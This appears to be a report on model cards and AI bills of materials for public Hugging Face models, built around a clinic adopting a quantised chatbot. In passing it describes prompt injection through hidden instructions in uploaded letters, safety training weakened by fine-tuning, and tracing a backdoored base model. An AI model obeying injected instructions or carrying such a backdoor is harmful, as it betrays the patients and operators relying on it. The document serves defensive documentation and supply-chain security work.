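Repositories with even a few likes are much more likely to have a model card. In *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub*, Schölzel (2024) found that just under 90% of repositories with at least three likes had a card, but only 15–20% of those cards had a heading about risk, bias, limitations, safety or ethics. He excluded one prolific account that published quantised models, so the sample underrepresents copies like the one the clinic downloaded.

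*Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2024) reports the lowest figure for risk documentation. In June 2024 the researchers collected data on 700,072 repositories and kept 456,545 that seemed ready to use, for instance because the hub's tools could run them. Of these, 21.6% had a risk heading. Some training software automatically creates a card from Hugging Face's template and leaves "More information needed" under the headings. After the researchers excluded empty and automatically generated sections, only 2.2% of the models had any risk documentation, about a tenth of the share that had a risk heading.

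| Audit | Models and date of data | Method | Has a card | Addresses risk or safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 74,970, whole hub, October 2022 | Keywords for each section | 43% | 17.4% of cards have a limitations section |
| Pepe and colleagues | 389 popular models, February 2023 | People read each card | Not reported | 18% describe bias |
| Schölzel | Models with three or more likes, to September 2023 | Words in headings | Just under 90% | 15–20% of cards |
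| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 usable models, June 2024 | Headings, then a check for content | Not reported | 21.6% have a heading, 2.2% have content |
| González and colleagues | 1,533,973, whole hub, March 2025 | Whether the card has any text | 68.5% | Not counted |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 selected cards, 2025 | Three levels of detail | All, by design | About 65% address safety evaluation |
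| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded, January 2026 | Keywords, for risk and safety | 99.6% | 75.2% |

Audits of popular models describe what people usually download, but an audit of the whole hub is needed to see what publishers usually upload. In Liang and colleagues' data, fewer than half of the models had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. Dataset documentation follows the same pattern. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) reports that every suggested section was filled in for 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of those nobody had downloaded. Within Chae and colleagues' top 500 models, downloads did not predict how many risk-related words a card contained. That does not contradict the pattern, because comparing popular models with each other cannot show how they differ from the rest.

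The volunteer's copy is far outside the top 500, so the 99.6% figure is of little use to the clinic. An average across the whole hub is also a poor match because it includes abandoned experiments that no clinic would consider. Chakraborti and colleagues' usable models are the closest match, and their figure is the lowest. It may be somewhat too low, since their software looked for risks in a designated section and could miss a warning elsewhere in the card. But *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026), which checked automatically generated inventories, also found a safety-risk entry for under 10% of about 98,000 models.

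Counts across a whole hub also treat copied cards as separate documents. González and colleagues found that one card for a copy of a Llama model had 290 near-identical counterparts, and one for an image generator had 715. Copying a card is the easiest way for the volunteer to meet the first two standards, but any refusal scores in the copied card would have been measured on someone else's weights.

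### Vague and checkable statements

Pepe and colleagues quote a sentence from the card of OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta: "OPT-175B has limitations in terms of bias and safety." The sentence describes a different model, 1,400 times larger, but a keyword search would still count it as a disclosure of bias. It also gives no examples of the limitations or their frequency. The same sentence would be true of any language model, so it cannot help anyone choose between two of them.

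A checkable version might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> We gave OPT-125m (commit 3f2a9c1) 500 pairs of sentence openings that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", with random sampling turned off. It completed 61 of the openings about women with an insult and 22 of those about men. The openings, the completions and our rules for judging them are in bias-test.csv.

The commit identifies the exact files, and the attached openings and settings let somebody else repeat the test. The judging rules matter too, because two people may disagree about what counts as an insult. A publisher could still invent the results, but unlike the original sentence, this version gives readers enough detail to discover that in an afternoon.

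Some publishers already report specific test results that show a model's bias. Pepe and colleagues quote the card of a small DistilBERT model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Its makers tested it on the sentence "This film was filmed in COUNTRY", filling in the names of different countries. The model's probability that the sentence was positive was 0.89 for France and 0.08 for Afghanistan. Anyone can repeat this test in a few minutes, and a firm that planned to sort customer feedback from several countries would know that country names could skew its results.

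Readers need more than a number to check a claim. Chae and colleagues' proposed template gives "Refuses 95% of direct requests" as an example entry, which would mean little without the requests. The template does ask for the size of the test set, the evaluator and the date.

Longer model cards are not necessarily more informative. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers in 11.6% of limitations sections across Hugging Face, but in 89.2% of those for the 100 most downloaded models. A disclaimer such as "not intended for production" may protect the publisher and can be a fair warning, but users can't learn from it what goes wrong or how often.

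### What a shared template has achieved

The audits are evidence that model cards omit important facts, and the 947 section names are evidence that users cannot easily compare what the cards do disclose. Both are much weaker evidence that the lack of a common standard is the cause. Hugging Face already provides a template with a section called "Bias, Risks, and Limitations", but most publishers don't use that section, and most of those who keep the heading leave it empty. A voluntary standard that only added headings would probably result in more empty sections.

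Machine-readable fields are often blank too. In the 2023 hub data from Pepe and colleagues, 32% of models had a declared licence and about 14% had a tagged training dataset.

The makers of popular models have little excuse for not writing detailed cards, since writing one doesn't take long. In a study by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in an average of 40 minutes each. Running new safety tests takes longer, and publishers may see little reward for doing it. Chakraborti and colleagues studied 789 language models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and found that those with higher test scores were less likely to document risks.

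Changing a few companies' card templates may be an easier way to improve the cards people see most. These companies publish many of the most downloaded models, and each company's cards tend to follow its own pattern. Alibaba could improve the cards of nearly a fifth of the 500 most downloaded models by changing its template. This would not help volunteers who upload models, who would need software that fills in the facts it can read from the model files and a hub that prompts them for the rest at upload.

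There is even less evidence about security. None of these audits counted how many cards declare whether a model needs custom code, which version of the loading library fixes known flaws, or what hash the chat template should have. Liu and Tsai's check of popular GGUF repositories comes closest, but it covered only the details needed to reproduce a quantised file. Chae and colleagues' information security list includes "malware" and "phishing" but not "pickle", "backdoor" or "signature".

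## Proposed security and safety fields for model cards

Few model cards cover security, partly because the usual template, Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, has no heading for it. The template has headings for bias, carbon emissions and a glossary, and the line that names the base model is optional.

Three proposals would change this. Engineers at Red Hat want a specification with required fields, Appel would add a security section to the existing card, and Chae and colleagues would publish a separate safety card. To compare them, suppose the firm in the running example honestly completes all three for its fine-tuned model. The firm's entries and figures below are fictional.

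### A specification with required fields

Sidhpurwala and colleagues want every model card to contain the same minimum set of fields, so that companies can compare models when choosing between them. They would keep the nine original sections, add or expand five fields, and require everything except the references.

| Field | What the publisher records | The firm's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and use | Who should use the model, for what, how, and how well it works | Customer-service staff can use the model to draft replies about orders, deliveries and refunds. In our trial, staff sent 412 of 500 drafts unchanged. |
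| Scope | Known problems that the publisher cannot or will not fix | We do not support medical, legal or financial advice. The model has no protection against prompt injection, and we do not plan to add any. |
| Evaluation data | Test data, any standard evaluation framework, and the results | The model answered 31 of 200 harmful requests from a public test set. The base model answered 4. |
| Governance | How to reach the makers, and how they produced the model | Report problems through the form on our website. Two employees maintain the model. |
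| References (optional) | An inventory of components, a safety audit or a security audit | None |

Scope is the most important addition. The engineers give this example: "This is an LLM with no protections; prompt injections are out of scope." The firm's scope entry would be the most informative part of this card for the clinic, because patients will ask the help desk about prescriptions and the firm does not support medical advice.

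The field also protects the firm. Under the engineers' proposed process, a model's maker will probably close a safety report as invalid if the card excludes the use or topic it covers. If the clinic reported a wrong dose, the firm could reply that it had excluded medical advice. That seems fair for a customer-service model, but the proposal doesn't limit how much a publisher can exclude.

The engineers' example of intent and use has the opposite problem. They want publishers to describe how to use a model "with precise efficacy", but in their sample entry they promise images that are safe for children and "free of demographic bias". The entry contains no measurement, and no image generator is likely to meet that standard. Read literally, it would make every biased picture a safety hazard for the maker to deal with. The firm's figure of 412 drafts out of 500 is less impressive but much easier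 to check.

The results in a model card's evaluation data field are only as reliable as the test that produced them. Makers currently choose their own benchmarks, so a firm can test its model on 200 requests that it knows the model handles well. Sidhpurwala and colleagues therefore prefer standard safety evaluations and want a separate specification that sets minimum criteria for them.

They also call for cards in a common format that software can read and that is distributed with the model. A large company could then set up its systems to block any model whose card lacks a required field. The clinic has no such system, so it would benefit mainly from finding the same headings on every card.

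### A tenth section on security

Appel's proposed five-part section is meant to inform users and to make developers think about security while they write it. Appel cites interviews by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of machine-learning practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attack types the interviewers mentioned.

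| Part | What the publisher records | The firm's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Sensitivity of the data, scale of deployment, who has access, what attackers could gain | We trained on real conversations. Anyone can download the model. An attacker could profit by changing the payment details it gives to customers. |
| Training and evaluation data | Sources, and any cleaning or training against attacks | 40,000 conversations from two online shops and 12,000 examples that another company's model wrote. Software removed names and card numbers. We did not look for poisoned examples. |
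| Model security | Defences applied to the model itself, such as pruning or inspection; any watermark | One backdoor scanner found nothing. No pruning and no watermark. |
| Stealing and inference attacks | Query limits, monitoring of users, logins, secure storage | The demonstration on our website allows 100 queries an hour. Downloaded copies have no limits. |
| Security testing | Tests such as simulated attacks, and their results | We tried 300 prompt injections, and 114 succeeded. No outsider has tested the model. |

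The entry on prompt injection is more useful than the corresponding one under Red Hat's scope field, where the firm wrote that it had no protection, because it reports how often an attack works. If the clinic plans to let patients upload letters, an attack success rate of 38% is a good reason to reconsider.

The part on stealing and inference attacks suits a company that runs a model on its own servers for customers, because it can limit queries, watch for suspicious patterns and require a login. The firm can do this for the demonstration on its website, but not for the clinic's copy or an attacker's. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can query them without limits or monitoring. Model stealing, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers, is also hardly a threat when the model is free to download.

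Inference attacks are still a risk, however, because the firm trained on real people's conversations. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. For a public model, the relevant defences are those the firm applied before release. It could have removed personal details, tested whether the model repeats its training text, or used differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the model. Appel discusses differential privacy elsewhere in the article but not in the section. A version for public models should replace the query limit with questions about these steps.

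The risk analysis has a similar problem. The firm cannot know how widely people will deploy its model or how many will have access to it, since potentially anyone could. The clinic could answer both questions for its own help desk, but the firm writes the card.

Appel also proposes four additions to datasheets, the equivalent documents for datasets. Dataset makers would state whether the dataset's purpose makes it a likely target, what they did to defend against attacks, which attacks have succeeded, and whether they will issue security updates. The list of successful attacks could be especially valuable, because it would give users one place to learn that somebody had poisoned a dataset.

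### A separate safety card

The template from Chae and colleagues is much longer than the other two. It begins with a statement that the card is a disclosure and not a guarantee of safe use, then has eight more sections. Chae and colleagues prioritize the hidden heritage problem over benchmark scores.

| Section | What the publisher records | The firm's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and deployment | Version, type, size, access to tools, uses, assumptions about deployment | Chat model with 27 billion weights and no tools. Others may modify it, and we cannot monitor them. |
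| Heritage | Exact base model; merging and other changes; models that wrote training data, served as a teacher or judged answers | Base: the laboratory's chat model, commit 8c1d04e. Another company's closed model wrote 23% of our training examples. |
| Alignment provenance | Each stage of safety training, and whether people or AI gave the feedback; adversarial testing | We did no safety training. The laboratory's card describes the earlier stages. |
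| Observed behaviour | Responses to direct, reworded, fictional and gradually escalating harmful requests; medical advice; bias; risks specific to open weights | It answered 31 of 200 direct harmful requests and gave dosing instructions for 22 of 50 questions about medicines. After training on 100 more harmless examples, it answered 118 of the 200. |
| Quantitative evidence (optional) | Benchmark scores | None |
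| Limitations and gaps | Known failures, and what nobody has tested | It invents order numbers. We tested only in English and did not test quantised copies. |
| Notice for derivatives | Which results still hold after a change | These results apply only to commit 5e72b90. Test again after any change. |
| Related documents | Use policy, licence, contact for safety concerns | Apache 2.0. No use policy. Contact form on our website. |

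This card is the best of the three on lineage. It would show that nearly a quarter of the firm's training examples came from another company's model, which nobody could find in the model tree. Publishers can also tick "unknown" when asked whether training used synthetic data, which is better than forcing them to guess or leave a blank. The other two proposals have no dedicated field for the risks specific to open weights, such as how easily further training removes the safeguards.

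Chae and colleagues want the section on observed behaviour to contain concrete statements that readers can check, but many of its entries are tick boxes. A publisher could tick "Refuses explicit self-harm instructions" after trying a single request. Another box records whether the model avoids giving treatment or prescription instructions. The clinic needs more detail, because its help desk should tell patients whether a prescription is ready but not how many tablets to take. The template also has no entry for how often a model refuses harmless requests, and a model that often did so would be useless as a help desk.

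Under the notice for derivatives, anyone who modifies or redistributes a model, as the volunteer does, must update or replace the card. They may refer to the original card but not copy it word for word. The notice also requires new tests after distillation, added synthetic data, merging or retraining for alignment. It omits quantisation, which would be easy to add, so a volunteer could reasonably conclude that a quantised copy needs a new card but no new tests.

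### What the three cards would reveal

The proposals differ in purpose as much as in content.

| | Sidhpurwala and colleagues | Appel | Chae and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Let users compare models, and settle which reports of hazards are valid | Make developers consider security, and record their defences | Explain where behaviour came from and how it fails |
| Main readers | Companies that build on models, their software, and people who report flaws | Developers and users of machine-learning systems | Developers who modify or deploy public models |
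| Required fields | All except references | None marked as compulsory | None; all but the benchmark scores are "strongly recommended" |
| Evidence | Results from safety evaluations, preferably standard ones | A description of defences, and the results of any security tests | Observed behaviour, with the size, date and judge of the test |
| Derivatives | No special provision | No special provision | Detailed lineage, a notice, and new tests after a change |

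The next table shows whether the clinic would learn of each risk from the firm's completed cards.

| Risk to the clinic | Red Hat's specification | Appel's section | Chae and colleagues' card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients ask about medicines, which the firm never intended | Yes, under scope | No | Yes, with a count |
| Fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals | Yes, if the firm tested them | No | Yes |
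| The model obeys instructions hidden in a patient's letter | Yes, under scope | Yes, with a count | Only as a tick box |
| The model repeats details from real conversations | Only through the existing section on training data | Partly, from the sources and cleaning | Barely |
| Another company's model shaped the answers | No | Partly, under data sources | Yes |
| The base model has a backdoor that nobody has found | No | Only that one scan found nothing | No |
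| Loading the files runs code, or the chat template adds instructions | No | No | No |
| Quantisation changed the model's behaviour | No | No | Only that nobody has tested it |

All three proposals mostly cover how a model behaves and how its makers trained it. They have no dedicated field for the file format, custom code, the safe version of the loading library, or the chat template, so none of the three cards would have warned anyone about the Malspark files or a malicious pickle.

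The firm would also do better to combine the three proposals than to fill in each one separately. One page could hold Red Hat's scope entry, Chae and colleagues' heritage and test counts, Appel's entries on data cleaning and security tests, and the four facts about the files. Mamirov and colleagues suggest a common core of 20 to 30 fields for all high-impact models, which would leave enough room for these entries.

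The clinic would still have to find the firm's page, since it downloaded the volunteer's copy. The volunteer could link to that page from the copy's own card and add the quantisation settings and new refusal results, which would take far less work than completing a safety card from scratch.

### Cards for whole applications

The clinic's patients will never use the model on its own. They will use a help desk in which the model works with standing instructions, a connection to the appointment book and perhaps a guardrail, meaning software that checks questions and answers for problems. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, propose a "hazard-aware system card" for the whole application. Its essential parts are:

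- a blueprint of the application, with its components, data flows, models and intended scope;
- a log of hazards that the developers found before release, with the probability of each and the guardrail that addresses it;
- a list of the security and safety problems fixed in the current version.

A hypothetical case in the paper shows why a model card cannot replace a system card. Users of a health chatbot discover they can get dangerously wrong medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The developers change the instructions of a separate model that checks medical questions and add a line to the chatbot's instructions. They then publish version 1.3 of the system card, with an identifier for the hazard and a description of the changes. The main model's weights have not changed, so its model card doesn't need to change.

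The same division applies to the clinic. The firm can report how often its model follows hidden instructions, but only the clinic or its software supplier knows whether a model that follows them could open another patient's record, because that depends on the appointment system's permissions. The engineers argue that access rules and stored data often matter more than the base model in assistants that look up documents before answering. The clinic would therefore use the firm's model card to choose a model, and write or request a system card to decide whether the finished help desk is safe to open to patients.

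Red Hat's *AI System Card* (2026) for its customer-support chatbot, Ask Red Hat, identifies the main model as IBM's Granite-3.2-8B-Instruct, names the guardrail model, and prints the chatbot's standing instructions in full. Red Hat also discloses that the main model has had no safety alignment and may produce problematic outputs in response to specially crafted prompts. This disclosure is unusually frank for a vendor, and customers can infer from it that the application depends heavily on its guardrail.

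The card does not meet the engineers' own standard, though. It has no log of unresolved hazards and no probabilities, although both belong to a part of the framework the engineers call essential, and it has no test results. The list of fixes mostly describes repairs instead of problems. For example, a customer cannot work out from the entry "Upgrade Granite Guardian to 3.3 model (fixed in Nov 2025)" what might have gone wrong before November.

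The framework also has a loophole, because naming the inference engine (the program that runs the model) is optional and a card should mention only problems in the components it lists. A company that ran its model on SGLang could leave SGLang off the card and thereby omit the flaw that let chat templates run commands. Red Hat names the engine on its own card, and the framework should require others to do so.

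Red Hat listed seven system cards for its products in June 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also publish documents that they call system cards. Sidhpurwala and colleagues object that these documents differ too much in structure to compare easily, and that most are PDFs or web pages without machine-readable structure. They also object that the documents do not record which security and safety problems the current version fixes.

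### Use policies and licences

A firm can warn a clinic in a model card that its model is unsuitable for medical advice, but the card cannot forbid that use. Chae and colleagues therefore pair their safety card with an acceptable use policy and a licence that makes the policy legally binding.

Most publishers use licences written for ordinary open-source software. Of the 500 most downloaded models in Chae and colleagues' study, 61.4% had a permissive licence, including 223 models under Apache 2.0. A permissive licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute a work for any purpose, on light conditions such as keeping the copyright notice.

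Suppose the firm releases its model under Apache 2.0 and puts a policy against medical use on its website. The licence gives the clinic a perpetual and irrevocable right to use the model, and its conditions for redistribution do not restrict what the model is used for. The policy therefore forbids a use that the licence permits. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence often prevails in such a conflict. If the firm wrote the ban into the licence, it could no longer call the licence open source, because the Open Source Initiative's definition rules out restrictions on fields of use.

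Chae and colleagues also mistakenly cite section 9 of Apache 2.0 as evidence that users need not accept the licence, though their argument holds without that citation. Section 9 concerns warranties that a redistributor may offer, as their own marked-up copy of the licence shows.

The policy might still bind the clinic as a separate contract, but only if the clinic had agreed to it or at least had proper notice of it. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Chae and colleagues cite a 2014 appeal in which the bookseller Barnes & Noble could not enforce such terms against a customer. A policy that the model card does not mention would be even harder to enforce.

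Some developers avoid the conflict by writing their own licences. Meta includes a use policy in its licence for Llama, and 17.8% of the 500 models had a custom licence of this kind. The five major policies that Chae and colleagues compare all forbid harm, lawbreaking and deception, but they differ on other uses. For example, DeepSeek's covers military use and Stable Diffusion's covers medical use. Derivatives can have more than one set of terms. DeepSeek's distilled models come under both the permissive MIT licence and the licences of the models they started from.

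Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence with Meta's Llama 4 use policy attached. The publisher could end the licence of anyone who seriously breached the policy. Anyone who distributed a derivative would also have to state prominently in an accompanying model card that they had changed the model. The volunteer would therefore have to publish a card, but would have to carry over only the attribution notices from the firm's card and could legally drop the warning about medical advice. To keep safety information attached to a model, the licence should require people to keep the warnings too.

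The revised licence may also have a weak legal basis. Open-source licences depend on copyright, which requires human authorship, and Chae and colleagues think weights are less likely than source code to qualify for it. They extend their licence to "intellectual property or other rights", but it is unclear which other rights the firm would have in the weights. They also acknowledge that publishers often have no practical way to monitor how people use a downloaded model. A use policy is therefore most likely to influence organisations that read licences and want to comply, which may well include the clinic.

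### Other templates and adoption

The field that would help the clinic most is the "clinical boundary" required by the template for medical models in *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026). It specifies who may use the model, at what point in their work, and who checks the result. For the help desk, the entry might read, "Patients may ask about appointment times and whether a prescription is ready. A pharmacist answers all questions about doses." The template also links each model version to a hash, its training configuration and the code version.

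*A Sketched Proposal for Interrogatory, Low-Friction Model Cards*, a forum post, has the strictest demands for evidence. For each performance claim, publishers would have to give the version of the test data, the exact script and a hash of the test run. They would also have to describe at least three concrete unsafe uses and one situation in which the model does worse than a baseline. The author estimates that a first card would take four to ten hours. These rules would improve all three of the firm's cards, because a reader could repeat the test that produced the figure of 31 harmful answers out of 200.

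In *AI Model Cards*, Mehraj, Cao and colleagues propose a template based on their reading of 90 popular cards from four hubs in April 2025. Of these cards, 34 mentioned risks, but only four mentioned measures against those risks. Seven described security measures, and none contained a safety or security policy. The template has separate entries for safety measures, security measures, the policy behind them, the severity of each risk, and what the developer did about it.

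Nvidia has gone further than most developers. Mehraj and colleagues found that it puts information on bias, privacy, safety and security on a separate page of its catalogue called Model Card++. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examined the documentation of ten models from the most downloaded open-weight developers of 2025. For six models, the documentation described at least briefly how the developer filtered the training data, though the descriptions for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 were only one to three sentences long. The documentation generally did not cover resistance to tampering or tests of the effects of tampering. Most of these developers would therefore need to run new tests to have much to enter under Chae and colleagues' open-weight risks.

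No major developer or hub appears to have adopted any of the three proposals in full. Red Hat's engineers acknowledged in 2025 that several of their own extensions to model cards were still outstanding. Hugging Face's guidance covers parts of the proposals. Its template includes out-of-scope uses, which overlap with Red Hat's scope field, and an optional assessment of societal harms such as risks to children. Its *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends safetensors over pickle, and advises publishers of quantised copies to link to the original and document differences in performance. The checklist does not include security tests or a repeat of the refusal tests.

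The checklist describes one feature that could support much better safety reporting. Publishers can store test results in a small structured file, and anyone else can submit results for a model, which the hub displays with a "community" badge. This works only for benchmarks the hub supports. If Hugging Face added a standard refusal test, anyone with a suitable computer could run it on the volunteer's 4-bit file and post the result on the page where the clinic downloads the file, even if neither the firm nor the volunteer had run any tests.

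## Machine-readable inventories of models and data

Suppose a hospital group takes over the clinic. The group runs 60 applications, some bought and some built by its own staff, and several of them use public models. Researchers then report a backdoor in the laboratory's base model. The group's security officer needs to know which applications contain that model or anything made from it.

The officer could not answer this even with excellent model cards. The laboratory's card describes its model, but the laboratory doesn't know who runs it. The card for the help desk's copy is on the volunteer's page, with nothing linking it to an application in a clinic. The officer would have to work out which models each application uses, find each card, and follow the links to earlier models by hand.

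### How an inventory works for ordinary code

Security teams track what ordinary code contains with a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components. The US National Security Agency describes it as a nested inventory, or "list of ingredients" (NSA, 2026). It is nested because components contain other components, many of them unknown to the buyer.

Each entry in an SBOM gives a component's name and version, usually with an identifier in a shared naming scheme. Public databases describe known flaws under CVE numbers and list the versions that each flaw affects. A scanner compares the two. For the flaw in Hugging Face's library of image models, which version 1.0.26 fixed, it reports every application that contains an earlier version of the library. Sidhpurwala and colleagues explain that scanners also use standard severity scores to order the flaws they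 report, so nobody has to study each one.

This method depends on stable names and ordered version numbers, and public models are weaker on both. A model's name on the hub can pass to an unrelated user, and a commit identifier such as 8c1d04e does not show whether it is older or newer than 5e72b90.

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the inventory to models and datasets. It overlaps with other records a model may have but serves a different purpose. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) distinguishes it from a model card, which mainly documents behaviour and intended use for human readers. A lineage record covers only a model's ancestry, so it can be one part of an AIBOM. A signature covers the finished files but does not list what went into them.

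### CycloneDX and SPDX

Most AIBOMs use CycloneDX or SPDX, both of which began as SBOM formats. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit security community, and its version 1.7 became an Ecma International standard in December 2025 (*Standard ECMA-424*, 2025). SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation, and its version 3.0 added separate profiles, or sets of fields, for AI and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) finds that the two formats have comparable core capabilities and that organisations choose between them according to their own priorities.

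CycloneDX puts most facts about a model inside the model's own entry, while SPDX describes each model and dataset separately and connects them with named relationships, such as `trainedOn`.

| What the officer needs to know | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model | `name`, `version`, `purl` (a standard identifier), `hashes` | Name, version, download location, hashes |
| Its base model | `pedigree.ancestors` | `descendantOf`, a link to another model |
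| Its training data | `datasets`, with a separate entry for each | `trainedOn`, a link to a dataset |
| Known vulnerabilities | A `vulnerabilities` list in the same file | `hasAssociatedVulnerability`, a link to a vulnerability |
| Limits and hazards | `technicalLimitations`, `ethicalConsiderations` | `limitation`, `safetyRiskAssessment` |
| Sensitive personal data | The classification of each dataset | `useSensitivePersonalInformation` |
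| Custom code and chat template | No dedicated field, but each can have an entry as a file | No dedicated field, but each can have an entry as a file |

The last row is encouraging because SBOMs were designed to record library versions, and none of the three proposed model cards had a place for the loading library's version. The group could also list the chat template as a file with its own hash.

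The fields on hazards are less useful. According to the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.ModelCard*, CycloneDX took its model card fields largely from Google's TensorFlow Model Card Toolkit. These fields cover fairness and performance in some detail but do not cover attacks or security tests. In SPDX, the safety field gives one of four levels, from low to serious, without identifying the hazard. SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment* bases these levels on the European Union's method for general product safety and notes that they differ from the categories in the EU AI Act, so "high" is not a legal classification.

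Neither CycloneDX nor SPDX requires publishers to name the base model. CycloneDX requires only a type and a name for each component. The conformance rules of SPDX's AI profile require two statements about the licence but none about which models the model derives from. A minimal example from the SPDX AI Working Group records how much electricity the model uses per query but not what it was made from.

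SPDX 3.0 also has no relationship for distillation. Its `descendantOf` link doesn't distinguish a fine-tuned model from a merged or quantised one, though Hugging Face's header does. This may improve, since *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes a trial version with a revised AI profile, more provenance information, and 76 relationship types instead of 59.

### An entry for the clinic's model

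The worked example in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* describes a speech model and names its base model under `pedigree.ancestors`. Following that pattern, part of the entry for the clinic's copy might look like this, with invented names and a shortened hash:

```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "publisher": "volunteer",
  "name": "service-model-27b-q4",
  "version": "9d41f7e",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "6b1f...c209" }],
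  "pedigree": { "ancestors": [{
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "small-firm/service-model-27b",
    "version": "5e72b90",
    "pedigree": { "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "laboratory/chat-27b",
      "version": "8c1d04e"
    }]}
  }]}
}
```

The laboratory appears only in the innermost block. The help desk's full inventory would also include entries for llama.cpp, the chat template, the firm's training data and the software that connects to the appointment book.

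### Tracing a backdoored base model

With such an inventory for every application, the officer could respond to the announcement in four steps.

1. Search all 60 inventories for `laboratory/chat-27b`, both as a component and as an ancestor. A search of component names alone would miss the help desk. So would a search for the hash of the laboratory's files, because fine-tuning and quantisation produce different files.
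2. Compare the commits. If an intruder replaced the laboratory's files in one commit, only models made from that commit are suspect. If the backdoor came from poisoned training data, every release trained on that data is suspect. Because commits have no order, the researchers must list the affected ones and cannot simply write "all versions before 1.0.26".
3. Look for further derivatives, including any that the group's own staff made and used elsewhere.
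4. Block new installations of every model found, and decide what to do about the applications already running. The clinic might answer patients by telephone for a week while somebody tests its copy.

Matches give the officer a short list to test. They do not prove that the clinic's copy still has the backdoor, since fine-tuning sometimes removes one. A VEX statement, a machine-readable notice of whether a known flaw affects a product, could record the result of each test.

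If the firm never filled in the `base_model` line on its card, whoever compiled the help desk's inventory could trace the model from the volunteer to the firm but no further. The inventory would lack its innermost block, and a search for the laboratory's model would not return the help desk. The officer would get the same result if the help desk had nothing to do with the laboratory, and might well tell the clinic that it is safe, whereas an officer with no inventory would at least know that somebody had to ask.

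A blank entry should therefore mean "unknown" unless the publisher states that it trained the model from scratch. The CycloneDX schema in the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.Pedigree* has room for such a statement in the free-text notes beside the list of ancestors. But a search can easily miss free text, so a required value of "none", "known" or "unknown" would work better.

### What 97,940 generated inventories contained

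Very few publishers write an AIBOM, so software usually generates one from the information on the model's page. Erfan and colleagues measured how complete these generated AIBOMs are. They collected records of 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran OWASP's AIBOM generator on each. The tool reads a model's card, tags and configuration, writes a CycloneDX file, and scores it out of 100.

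The score depends on how many of the expected fields are present in five categories:

score = P × Σ (fields present ÷ fields expected) × weight

P is a penalty factor for missing fields that the tool classifies as critical or important. For example, a file that lacks at least five important fields loses 5% of its score.

| Category | Weight | Average coverage | Individual fields |
|---|---|---|---|
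| Required structure | 20 | 100% | Format, serial number and version in every file |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.0% | Supplier and purpose in nearly all; field of use in 4 files |
| Basic facts | 20 | 81.8% | Name, version and identifier in all; licence in 73.1% |
| Model card | 30 | 19.5% | Datasets in 39.4%; technical limitations in 16.7%; safety risks in 9.8% |
| External references | 10 | 68.0% | Link to source code in 58.7%; link to a paper in 13.5% |

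The average score was 54.3, which Erfan and colleagues call moderately complete. That label is generous, because a model with almost no documentation still gets nearly 47 points. The generator can always fill in a name, a serial number and a link. A file with the lowest coverage found in every category would get 49.1 points, or 46.6 after the 5% penalty, and 46.6 is also the lowest score in the study. The best files scored 68.7, so what publishers wrote added at most about 22 points.

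Some of the gaps come from the generator. Seven of the model card fields, including intended use and test metrics, were missing from all 97,940 files. Some popular models almost certainly have cards that state their intended use, and Mamirov and colleagues found evaluation metrics on most of the cards they rated. The generator probably failed to find this information or to put it in the right field. Similarly, nearly every file had a description, but only 211 contained more than placeholder text.

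Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction rules may have affected the results. They inspected 100 files by hand, but compared their recorded scores with the tool's own reports rather than with the model cards, so they could not tell whether the tool had read the cards correctly. The zeros are best treated as a finding about this one program. The figures for licences and datasets are more believable as rough estimates of what publishers declare in machine-readable form.

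In the study, some kinds of documentation also tended to occur together. Among models that linked to a paper and named a dataset, 49.0% of inventories listed technical limitations, compared with 7.2% where both were missing. Among the models with a paper and a dataset, however, those with a licence listed limitations less often (37.0%) than those without one (83.6%). The study does not establish why, though many of the unlicensed models may share a template.

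Many of the 269 files with the top score describe GGUF copies of well-known models. A volunteer can evidently get the top score by copying a good model card, so the score doesn't indicate whether the information applies to the copied model.

The tool scores neither the base model nor a hash of the files, which is its most serious limit for the officer. Erfan and colleagues collected base-model information from the hub, but it is not among the fields they report. An inventory could score 68.7 and still be useless for tracing a backdoor. The study does not estimate how often such a search would succeed, and it covers only the most downloaded 3.3% of the hub, which probably excludes the volunteer's copy.

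### Whether a generated inventory adds information

A generator that reads only the model card makes the card's facts searchable, which is enough for the officer if the card names the base model. It cannot supply facts the publisher left out, but it can list what is missing so that a buyer can ask for it.

A generator that examines the model's files can compute hashes, identify the file format, list any scripts and extract the chat template without trusting the publisher. Comparing weights could also identify an ancestor model missing from the inventory. Bennet describes a demonstration tool that gathers facts from a model's documentation and source code, then flags conflicts, such as differing statements of the licence.

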